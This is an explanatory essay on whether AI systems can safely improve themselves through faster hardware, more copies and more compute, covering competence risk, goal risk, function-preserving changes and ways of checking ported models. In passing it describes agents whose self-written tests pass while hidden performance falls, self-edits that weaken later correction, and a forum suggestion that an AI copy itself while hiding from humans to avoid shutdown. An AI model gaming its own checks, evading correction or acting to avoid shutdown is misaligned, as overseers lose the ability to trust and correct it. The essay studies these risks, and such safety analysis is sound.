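# AI self-improvement through faster hardware, more copies and more compute

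## The argument that faster or more numerous AIs need little checking

AI self-improvement is any process in which an AI system's work makes that system or its successor better at its tasks. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better designer, which could then do the same. If these rounds follow one another quickly, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, a period that writers on the subject call the takeoff.

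An AI can improve in two broad ways. It can change its algorithm, for instance by retraining its weights (the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what the model does with its input) or by rewriting the code and instructions around them. Or it can keep the same algorithm and use more or better computers to run faster, run several copies at once, or spend more computation on each problem. An AI that changes its algorithm may make itself worse without noticing. Using more computing seems to avoid this danger, because the AI itself stays the same. If so, these gains need little testing, and a takeoff driven by them could be very fast.

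### How an AI can make itself worse without noticing

Competence risk is the chance that a change to an AI makes it worse at its tasks, perhaps without its noticing. All software engineering carries some of this risk, but a human engineer keeps her judgement when her program breaks, while an AI that edits its own algorithm has to judge the new version with the faculties it is about to replace. If it misunderstands some area of mathematics, it will probably write poor tests for that area, and a successor with the same misunderstanding will pass them and go on to judge the next version. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) lists testing and the measurement of intelligence among the intrinsic difficulties of self-improvement. Tests of current skill would also miss the self-edits described in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property,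 Not a Behavioral One* (2026), which keep short-term performance up while weakening the effect of later correction.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this situation. They gave seven language models a weak program for playing an Atari game, along with a set of tests, and let each model rewrite both over ten rounds. They also scored the programs on an evaluation that the models never saw, in which the game behaved slightly differently. Across 35 pairings of model and game, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play on the hidden evaluation. In one run of the game Breakout, the hidden score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly every test the model had written.

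Some of those 15 are probably not cases of decline. Six scored −21, the lowest possible score in Pong, so the model may never have found a working strategy to lose. The models also edited a game-playing program rather than themselves, so the judge was as good in round ten as in round one. An AI that edited its own algorithm could not assume that its judge would stay as good.

How bad could it get? Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out a worst case. Their agent can rewrite itself at any step, and it discounts the future: a reward one step away counts for γ times as much as a reward now, with γ below 1. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues had shown that the option to self-modify does no harm to an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek and colleagues let the agent fall short of the best choice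 by up to ε. By step t it can then lose, compared with an agent that has not modified itself, as much as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1−γ) ).

This happens because the agent discounts harm at step t by a factor of γ^(t−1), so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε today can accept a self-modification that causes a loss of ε / γ^(t−1) at step t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can collect at most 10 in total, and the possible loss grows by about 11% a step until it reaches 10 at step 67. This is a bound, not a forecast, and it assumes that the agent has unlimited power to self-modify and that no humans can step in. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs does not deteriorate in this way.

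### Why checking would slow a takeoff

If self-edits can go wrong unnoticed, someone has to check them, and the checks take time and reject some good edits along with bad ones. If each round has a 1% chance of letting a harmful edit through, the chance of at least one harmful edit after a hundred independent rounds is about 63%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) generalizes the problem by modeling the check as a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The gate's false-acceptance rates must sum to a finite number over all rounds to keep the risk bounded, while its correct-acceptance rates must sum to infinity to keep improvement going. The gate therefore has to grow stricter over time, but not so strict that progress stops. The paper derives conditions under which no gate can meet both requirements, and others under which one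 can.

The AI is badly placed to run this gate itself. Guo and colleagues prove that the probabilities of rejecting a good edit and accepting a bad one add up to at least 1 minus the distance between the evidence the agent sees in the two cases. A distance of 0 means that good and bad edits look identical to the agent. If the distance is 0.2, at least one of the two errors has a probability of 40% or more. They propose a small outside check that compares each new program with the old one on games the agent cannot see and returns only "accept" or "reject". In one longer run, the check accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 later proposals, which held the hidden score at 13.8. It was wrong to accept the second version, because the first had a hidden score of 17.6.

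That run illustrates how checking can slow improvement, since the system went nineteen rounds without getting better, though nothing got much worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) applies the same rule to robotics, arguing that no changeable component should both propose a change and judge it. It reports that one system's saved checker was wrong about 91% of the later trial runs it passed. If developers (or cautious AIs) insist on an independent judge, a takeoff that depends on edits to algorithms can go no faster than the judge can evaluate them.

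### Three gains that leave the algorithm alone

Suppose an AI that fixes software bugs works for an hour on each bug report and finds the right fix 60% of the time. Its owner then gets ten times as much computing power and can use it in three ways.

- **Speed.** The same AI runs 10 times faster. Each report takes six minutes, and the success rate is still 60%. In an hour it gets through ten reports and repairs six faults on average.
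- **Copies.** The owner runs 10 copies, meaning ten instances with the same weights, and gives each its own report. They too repair six faults an hour on average, though any single report still takes an hour.
- **Compute per answer.** The owner lets the AI use 10 times the computation on a single report, so that it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks one. It handles as many reports as before, and its success rate may climb above 60%.

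Nobody has retrained or rewritten the AI in any of these cases. It only produces more work, so an owner who trusted it before the change seems to have the same reasons to trust it afterward. Hidden tests and outside judges therefore seem unnecessary.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Competence risk comes from changing the algorithm.
2. Running an AI faster, in more copies or with more compute per answer does not change its algorithm.
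3. So these gains cannot make the AI worse at any task.
4. These gains raise the AI's total output.

People draw two conclusions from these steps. **Conclusion A** is that gains of this kind need little checking. **Conclusion B** is that competence risk, which slows self-editing, would not slow a takeoff driven by these gains.

Step 3 follows from the first two only if premise 1 means that competence risk comes solely from changing the algorithm. That is a strong claim, because an AI can do badly when its situation changes even if its algorithm doesn't, and a tenfold speed-up changes its situation a good deal. Conclusion B also needs more than the four steps. The gains must be large enough, for long enough, to sustain a takeoff, which is a much stronger condition than some increase in output.

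The next section covers what "the same algorithm" means, which premise 2 depends on. The section after that covers the evidence that a copied or ported system still works as before, and so how much checking conclusion A requires. Later sections examine step 3 and premise 4 separately for speed, for copies and for compute per problem, because the answer differs between them. Two sections then test conclusion B, one on a takeoff through hardware alone (the "speed explosion", in which faster computers run faster AI designers) and one on a takeoff through more AI researchers of equal ability. The last section before the conclusions returns to premise 1 and covers when a riskier change to the algorithm is worth making.

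### Goal risk, which the argument leaves out

All four steps concern competence, but a change can also alter what an AI pursues. Goal risk is the chance of that happening. Competence and goals can easily change separately. Retraining might make an AI better at repairing software but less inclined to repair what its owner asks it to, and a test of skill would show only the improvement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists flawed self-evaluation and drift from the original objective as separate hazards of self-modifying agents. So even if every step above is sound, conclusion A also needs the premise that faster or more numerous AIs keep the goals they had.

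The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, comes close to supplying it. Lawfare published his paper in May 2024, and the Institute for Law & AI later republished it. His main thesis runs against the usual expectation that a capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that an AI has the same reason to avoid building a more capable AI as humans have: the new one may want something else and be strong enough to get it. (He means this as shorthand. The AI would act as if it were afraid.)

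Most of his case rests on training. A system trained on a reward tends to acquire goals that were only correlated with the reward. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. An AI that trained its successor would face the same problem. If it had come to value bending metal into paper clips and its successor learned to value casting them, the first AI would consider its successor a failure, however many paper clips the successor made.

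Salib then considers an AI that does no training at all. It could make millions of exact copies of itself, all with identical goals. Or it could improve its own hardware and run far faster, which he calls "a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement". This is the closest his paper comes to the argument above. But his reasoning depends only partly on the AI staying the same. He also writes that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which humans would probably notice and could stop. That reason is much weaker if the AI can rent the chips.

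He has doubts about both routes. His main worry about copies is that an AI's goals may refer to the AI itself. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, a copy with the same goal competes with it for metal. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He adds that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often act in ways that diverge from their members' goals. On hardware, he borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a computer emulation of a human brain running at very high speed. The emulation would almost necessarily become very different from the person it emulated. It would solve problems differently, weigh its time differently and find the physical world painfully slow.

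These are thought experiments, and Salib offers no measurements for them. The worry about self-referring goals depends on whether "I" in the AI's goal refers to one running instance or every instance of the model, and for a system that has only worked as one of many copies, "I" may have no settled meaning. The worry about speed is harder to dismiss because it applies to competence as well as goals. An AI whose response to any given input is unchanged can still do badly if running faster exposes it to inputs for which its old habits are wrong. Copies that start to read each other's messages can fail in the same way.

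When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, several readers commented on this part. One said that an uploaded human mind would be fairly comfortable with faster processors and more memory but far more hesitant about changes to its core algorithms. Another objected that self-improvement need not mean designing a successor to take charge, since an AI could also run more copies or build better processors. To address the problem of rival copies, a commenter proposed that the AI delete each copy after a short period or at the end of its task, and prevent copies from copying themselves. The commenter admitted that this carries some risk, but thought an AI would probably accept it if it was under pressure from competitors or afraid that humans would find it and shut it down.

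Keeping copies short-lived limits the divergence that builds up as they gather separate experiences, but it does less about goals that refer to the self. A copy with such a goal is a rival from the start, and the prospect of early deletion gives it a motive to resist. Something also has to make sure that the deletions happen, which is a form of checking.

Salib, who posts on the forum as petersalib, agreed that a small increase in processor speed would be unlikely to change an AI's goals. He also agreed that some improvements carry less risk than others, though he thought it hard to be certain which ones, and he thought the safer ones less likely to transform what an AI can do. If he is right about that, conclusion A may hold for modest gains while conclusion B fails, because the gains that escape the brake are too small to drive a takeoff. If he is wrong, that casts doubt on his own forecast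 that AI progress will level off for a time at about human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. He expects this because AIs will see the danger in stronger successors before they know how to give those successors the right goals. But an AI that declined to retrain itself for that reason could still become faster and more numerous throughout the pause.

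## What it means to leave an algorithm unchanged

According to Premise 2, running an AI faster, in more copies or with more compute per answer does not change its algorithm. Whether this is true depends on what "algorithm" means. The AI that fixes software bugs consists of a file of weights, a program that applies them to an input, and some instructions and tools around the model. If many instances work together, it also includes a scheme for dividing the work. More computing can change the instructions or the division of work without changing the weights.

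Computer scientists have no settled test for when two programs are the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise test could capture the intuitive notion. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and continues with the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. For the numbers 1 and 1,000,000, the division version finishes in one step and the subtraction version needs 999,999. But repeated subtraction is also a way to divide, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the two versions are the same algorithm.

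Comparing code line by line is too strict, because any rewording would count as a new algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) argues that comparing only inputs and outputs is too loose. For example, a fast method for finding the shortest set of links that connects a group of points gives the same answers as a brute-force search, but nobody would call them the same algorithm. For questions about risk, though, the loose comparison is the useful one, because an owner who wants to know whether her AI has become worse can ignore how it reaches its outputs as long as they stay the same.

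### Function-preserving changes

A change is function-preserving if the system afterwards gives the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, for every input. For a deterministic system that computes f before the change and f′ after it, this means

f′(x) = f(x) for every input x.

Most language models work differently. They compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then usually draws one at random. For such a system the condition is

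P′(y | x) = P(y | x) for every input x and every output y.

Two runs may then give different answers to one question although nothing has changed, just as two runs of the old system would.

If a change meets this condition, the AI is exactly as likely as before to get any given task right, provided the input is the same. Its goals, so far as they show in its outputs, also stay the same. Because the condition covers every input, no finite set of tests can establish that a change meets it. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function, but engineers can still prove that particular changes meet the condition.

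Speculative decoding, for example, speeds up a large model by having a small model (the drafter) guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, the software draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each guess and keeps the guess if the large model's probability for that token is at least r times the drafter's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement token from an adjusted distribution. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) gives that distribution as proportional to max(0, p − q), where p is the large model's probability for a token and q is the drafter's.

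Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the drafter gives each 0.5. The drafter guesses "yes" half the time, and the software always keeps it. It guesses "no" the other half, and the software keeps that with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so "no" comes out 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the software rejects "no" and replaces it with "yes", the only token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the drafter does. The totals are 70% "yes" and 30% "no", which match the large model's probabilities. In general, if the large model gives a token probability p and the drafter gives it q, the token comes out with probability min(p, q) + max(0, p − q), which equals p. The procedure adds a second model and is a different algorithm by most standards, but it computes the same function. The match is no longer guaranteed if engineers loosen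 the check to keep more guesses, as some do for extra speed.

The proof covers the method, but a program that implements it may still have bugs. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) describes tests on a small simulated model. With random draws off, the fast and slow versions produced identical sequences. With random draws on, they could only be compared statistically. The p-value was 0.029, meaning that two identical systems would differ by at least that much about 3% of the time. This passed the test's threshold of 0.01 but would have failed the more common one of 0.05.

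Rounding causes a further problem. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and two tokens with nearly equal probabilities may swap places. In *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rewrote the code that runs several language models. They left the weights unchanged and raised the speed-up over ordinary token-by-token generation from 4.46 times to 10.87 times for a single request. To measure the effect of rounding, the researchers fed the original fast system's outputs back through the model, which was set to always pick the most probable token. On this second pass, 0.72% of the tokens were no longer the top choice, nearly always because of a near-tie. That is about seven tokens in an answer of 1,000, so a test that required identical text would reject systems that work correctly.

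Task accuracy is too weak a test of whether a speed-up leaves an algorithm unchanged. Li and colleagues planted a fault in some systems that, after 2,048 tokens, artificially boosted every seventh token in the vocabulary. The fault's effect on benchmark accuracy was indistinguishable from zero. Their own test checks each token and rejects a system that departs from the model's top choice more often, or by wider margins, than the original does. Strictly speaking, few real speed-ups are function-preserving. Many preserve the function except at near-ties, where the model scores two or more tokens almost equally, but one swapped token can still change the rest of a long answer.

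### Weights, inference code, harness and organisation

People might use "algorithm" for any of at least four levels of an AI system: the weights, the inference code, the harness and, when several instances work together, their organisation. The inference code uses the weights to turn text into probabilities for the next token. The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and instructions. The organisation determines which instance does what, which messages each one reads and how the group reaches an answer.

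*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures. One builds the text that the model sees, another carries out the model's action and records what happened, and the last decides when to stop. An agent is then a pair (m, h) of a model and a harness. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and counts changes to either the model or the harness as self-improvement. It describes changes to the harness as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

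If a change to one of these levels preserves that level's function, it also preserves the function of the levels above. For example, if new inference code gives the same probabilities for every text, the same harness will behave as before, and so will the whole agent, unless the harness contains a clock, such as a time limit on each task. A new harness, by contrast, leaves the model's response to any given text unchanged but gives the model different texts, so the agent as a whole can become better or worse.

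Researchers who let a model edit its own harness guard against this. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model studies records of its own failures and proposes small edits to its harness, while its weights stay fixed. An evaluator that the model cannot change decides which edits to keep. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) likewise includes an external, read-only verifier in its general description of such systems. This precaution is needed because changes to the harness can make an AI worse even when its weights stay fixed.

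### One model, two harnesses

A test of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, shows how much can change while a model's weights stay fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and it scores an AI against human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra on it with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

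ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but the model ran at "max" reasoning effort for the first and "high" for the second. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points at max (from 62.7% to 98.6%) and by 45 points at high (from 54.8% to 99.9%). Extra compute doesn't explain the gain, because at max effort the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332, less than the Standard run's $26,098.

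OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rises from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% with one that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a similar effect.

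A change of harness often matters much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses for coding agents, and also reran unchanged setups. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did running the same setup again. There were exceptions, and their direction depended on the model. With one model, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, while with another it scored 14 points above one of them. A harness that suits an owner's current AI therefore may not suit the next one. Reruns are also a sensible baseline for any system with random outputs, since a function-preserving change should alter outcomes about as often as no change at all.

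These results show that the word "algorithm" is ambiguous in the argument. If it means the weights, premise 2 is true of all three gains, but premise 1 is false, because Astra did far worse under one harness than under another with the same weights. If it means the whole system of weights, code, harness and organisation, premise 1 is much closer to true, but premise 2 is false whenever the extra compute comes with a new way of using it.

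### Nine cases

The table applies the definition to nine changes. "Response to a given text" means the model's distribution over next tokens, and "answer to a given task" means the whole system's final output.

| Change | Weights | Response to a given text | Answer to a given task | Function-preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chip of the same design | Same | Same | Same, unless time limits matter | Yes |
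| Port to another kind of chip | Same | Same except at near-ties, if the new code has no bugs | Nearly the same | In intention; needs a check |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Same or rounded | Different | Different | No |
| Longer context window | Same if only the limit rises; new if it takes retraining | Same for texts that fitted before, without retraining | Different for longer tasks | Only for tasks that fitted before |
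| Larger thinking budget | Same | Same | Different | For the model, not the system |
| Voting among samples | Same | Same | Different | For the model, not the system |
| Team of copies with assigned roles | Same | Same | Different | For the model, not the system |
| Larger model, same training recipe | New | Different | Different | No |
| Model trained on its copies' outputs | New | Different | Different | No |

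Ports do go wrong in practice, so they need a check. Lower precision is easy to confuse with compact storage, which can preserve every weight exactly. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment found that most of a model's 16-bit weights could fit into 12 bits without loss, because the weights in any one channel of the model tend to be similar in size. A short list holds the exceptions, and the server compares every restored weight with the original, bit for bit. Ordinary low-precision arithmetic rounds instead, and it can change which token the model picks even when the top candidates were not nearly tied.

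A larger thinking budget lets the model write more reasoning text before it answers. The model still samples each token from the same distribution given the text so far, but the final answer depends on a longer text. This does not always help. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% at low effort.

Voting among samples from the same model can make a system more or less accurate. Suppose an AI answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The majority of three independent samples is then right 64.8% of the time. On a harder question, where the AI is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

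Running ten copies on separate tasks would count as function-preserving, because no copy affects another's input. The change stops being function-preserving once the copies have roles and read each other's work. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a case in which a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken game. With the same prompt and model, a harness with several agents took six hours and $200 to produce a working one. The team cost 22 times as much, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the organisation from that of the extra compute, but the new system did behave differently from the old one.

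### Why new weights bring back the full risk

Training a larger model by the same recipe does more than add compute. The training program stays the same, but it produces a new set of weights, and the resulting model may answer any question differently from its predecessor. Larger models have usually been better overall, so the risk of a worse model may be modest. But a model can improve on average while getting worse at a particular task, and its owner will learn of that only if someone tests the task.

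Training on the copies' outputs changes the algorithm, but this mistake is more tempting because running the copies does not. Suppose the owner of the bug-fixing AI runs a thousand copies for a month and trains a new version on the repairs that passed the AI's own tests. If those tests miss some kind of fault, repairs with that fault go into the training data as examples to imitate. Ren and colleagues classify training on self-generated data as a change to the model, alongside other kinds of retraining.

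After a function-preserving change, any difference from the old system beyond rounding is a fault, so a checker can find faults by comparing outputs, without knowing what a good answer looks like. New weights are supposed to behave differently, so the checker has to judge which differences are improvements, and the AI itself is a poor judge of that. The owner can keep the old weights and go back to them, but only if she notices that the new ones are worse. New weights also bring back goal risk because, as Salib argues, training can give a successor goals that its predecessor would reject.

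### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also distinguishes more computing from a better mind, describing three ways an intellect could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

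Running an AI faster moves it toward Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence, and running more copies moves it toward the collective form. Using more compute per answer can do either. An instance that does ten times as much reasoning on a chip ten times as fast uses the extra speed to finish in the original time, while making several attempts and choosing among them works like a small collective. Moving toward a form doesn't mean reaching it, since ten copies of a mediocre bug-fixer are far below Bostrom's thresholds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, a collective can improve by gaining members or by organising them better. Adding members can leave each one's function unchanged, but organising them better changes the system.

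None of the three gains directly improves quality, though Bostrom thinks that any one form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology for the others. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, finds this odd. He argues that processors had become enormously faster without that alone making AI any better, and that the improvements came from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. This is weak evidence against Bostrom's claim, because those processors did calculations for human researchers, while Bostrom is describing minds that could do the research themselves. But such minds would reach higher quality by writing new algorithms or training new weights, which exposes them to competence risk again. A takeoff that avoided this risk altogether would have to rely on greater speed and more copies.

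## Checking that a copied or ported system still works the same

A function-preserving change should leave every output as it was, so the system's owner can check it by comparing the new version's outputs with the old one's. This shows only whether the answers are the same as before, not whether they are good. Suppose the owner of the bug-fixing AI moves it to a new kind of chip. She can give both versions the same bug reports and compare their repairs. If the repairs differ by more than rounding can explain, something went wrong in the move. She doesn't need to be able to tell a good repair from a bad one, as she would if the AI had new weights and she wanted to know whether its answers had improved.

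### Checksums and identical outputs

The easiest check is to compare checksums of the weights before and after copying. A checksum is a short string that a program computes from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and a damaged copy has a chance of about 1 in 10^77 of producing the original string by accident. If the checksums match, the weights are the same, but the chip, the inference code or the harness may still differ.

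Comparing a copy's outputs with the original's tests the whole system at once, but even a perfect copy can fail an exact comparison. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and set to always pick the most probable token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

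The cause was rounding combined with server load. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can change the result. In an extreme case, working out 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20 from left to right gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. So two copies with the same weights and code can give different answers because one server is busier than the other.

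The engineers then rewrote the kernels (small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on the chip) so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new kernels were slower. In a separate speed test, a server took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests with the better of the two new versions, up from 26 seconds before. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for SGLang, a program for running language models.

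Even with these kernels, exact comparison mainly suits copies that run the same software on the same kind of chip, since a different chip may round differently. For a port, the owner can feed the old system's recorded answers through the new one and compare probabilities token by token, as Li and colleagues did, so that a different choice of token at one point doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

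Rounding differences are usually harmless when people only read the answers, but they can matter in training. Thinking Machines Lab also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another updates the weights according to how good the answers were. When the two programs rounded differently and nothing corrected for it, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training ran smoothly when the programs matched bit for bit, and also when they didn't match but the engineers added a correction. An owner who plans to train on her copies' outputs therefore needs a closer match than one who only uses the outputs.

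### Comparing distributions of answers

Sometimes the checker can see only the final answers, for example when a company rents out a model over the internet. If the model also picks its tokens at random, she has to compare distributions. The standard method is a two-sample test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted to language models. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the old and new systems are identical, an old answer should match a new one about as often as it matches another old one. Their measure of distance is

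(average match, old with old) + (average match, new with new) − 2 × (average match, old with new).

If answers are one token long and the old system answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, two of its answers match 58% of the time. If the new system gives each answer half the time, two of its answers match 50% of the time, as do an old and a new answer. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. For identical systems it is 0, apart from sampling noise.

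In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included lower-precision arithmetic and hidden watermarks. The test was much worse at detecting a drop from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It could usually detect extra training after only 42 steps, even when the training was on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

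Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights, and one was about as far from the original as a different model would be. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers. All of Together AI's services passed. The test can't determine why a service differs or whether its answers are worse. A service's distance from the original correlated only moderately with its difference in accuracy on coding problems.

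More recently, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. When they tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", its characteristic way of answering certain questions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was right 83.82% of the time through the official service and about 37% of the time through the shadow APIs. An AI that grows by buying copies of itself from someone else has to check that they really are copies, and keep checking, since a seller can switch models after the test.

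### Proofs for circuits and kernels

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, though engineers can sometimes try every input to a small component. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. With 32-bit numbers there are 2^64 pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second. Engineers instead connect the old and new circuits to the same inputs and add a part that outputs 1 if the results differ. A program then searches for an input that makes this part output 1. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits compute the same function.

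Numerical kernels are harder to check because of rounding. A kernel that multiplies two large matrices splits them into blocks. In exact arithmetic, the product is the same for any split, but on a chip, a different split changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the result. A proof can then show that the new kernel performs the right mathematical operation, or that its error stays below some limit, but often can't show that it matches the old kernel bit for bit.

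Verifying a whole AI service is much harder still. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a remote server ran a given model on a given input, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. The owner has to rely mostly on tests for everything between the circuit and the finished answer.

### The rule of three

How many tests are enough? Suppose the owner puts 3,000 inputs through both versions and finds no mismatch beyond rounding. If the true mismatch rate is p, this happens with probability

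(1 − p)^3000 ≈ e^(−3000p),

which equals 5% when 3000p is about 3. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/3000, or 0.1%. In general, n tests without a mismatch put the rate below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. A system that handles a million requests a day could still get 1,000 of them wrong at an error rate of 0.1%, and those 1,000 might have something in common. For example, if one bug report in 2,000 is in Thai and the ported AI garbles all of them, a random sample of 3,000 reports will contain no Thai report about 22% of the time.

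Mismatches are a bigger problem when AI agents run for a long time. At a mismatch rate of 0.1% per step, a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate must be about 0.001% per step, and confirming that takes around 300,000 steps without a mismatch. Short tests can't replace long ones. The fault Li and colleagues planted began after 2,048 tokens, so a test that stopped at 1,000 would never have caught it.

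Small differences can also add up over repeated ports. If an AI moves through 100 chip designs and each version differs from the previous one on 0.1% of inputs, the last could differ from the first on almost 10%. This is easy to guard against by recording the original system's answers once and comparing every later version with them. A series of edits to the algorithm has no such fixed reference, because each new version is meant to behave differently from the last.

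### When the weights stay the same and the AI gets worse

The best-documented failures of this kind are at Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version with a longer context window. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made the error much more common, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

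The second bug, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third bug was in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the bug made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying bug. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

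Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but these checks didn't reveal the faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark score may hardly change. Users began complaining in early August, and the company deployed a fix for the first bug on September 4, 30 days after the bug began.

Matched tests might have caught it sooner. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a sample of 375 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same chance would require about 1,700 requests on Amazon's cloud service, where the rate peaked at 0.18%, and at least 750,000 on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%. But the test requests would have to take the same route as real ones. An engineer who sent all her tests straight to a correctly configured server could run a million without seeing the fault.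 Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

A different set of faults appeared in 2026, this time in the harness. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in March and April made Claude Code worse, while the service that runs the models kept working normally. Two of the changes were deliberate. The company lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce waiting times, and it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Both were meant to change how the system behaved, so the old system's outputs couldn't be used as the correct answers.

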